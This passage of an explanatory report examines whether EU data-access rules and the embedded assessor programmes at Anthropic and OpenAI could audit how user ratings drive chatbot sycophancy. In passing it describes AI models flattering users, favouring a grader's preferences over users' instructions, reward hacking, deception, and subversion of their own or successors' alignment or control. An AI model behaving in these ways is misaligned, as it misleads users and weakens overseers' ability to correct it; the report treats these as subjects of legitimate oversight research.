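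Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including harm to fundamental rights. This access is well suited to studying ad delivery on Facebook or Instagram, but it covers a chat assistant only if the European Commission designates the service as a very large platform or search engine. The right to request data also doesn't oblige a company to train a second model without user ratings.

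### The embedded assessors

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the team's conclusions.

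Access this broad might allow an assessor to examine training rewards, but METR's first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An audit of user feedback could face the same problem, since competitors would want to know the weight on each reward. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

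OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's work comes closest to testing training rewards. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to find out whether training gives models an incentive for *subversion*, meaning attempts to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to provide model versions saved during training, relevant training data and records of changes made during training.

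These materials could also help an auditor trace sycophancy. Comparing saved versions would show when it increased, but not which reward caused the increase if several were active at once. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. But the current project is about subversion, and an assistant can flatter people without trying to escape anyone's control.

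Among the other three assessments, METR's will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire's will study models' internal activity to help monitor and debug training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Any of these could find sycophancy, but none of the four has a stated focus on how user ratings affect flattery or stereotyping.

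Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the arrangements in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

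Access to a company's Slack messages could matter a lot in an audit of drift, since OpenAI staff reportedly discussed the model's sycophancy there before the April 2025 update.
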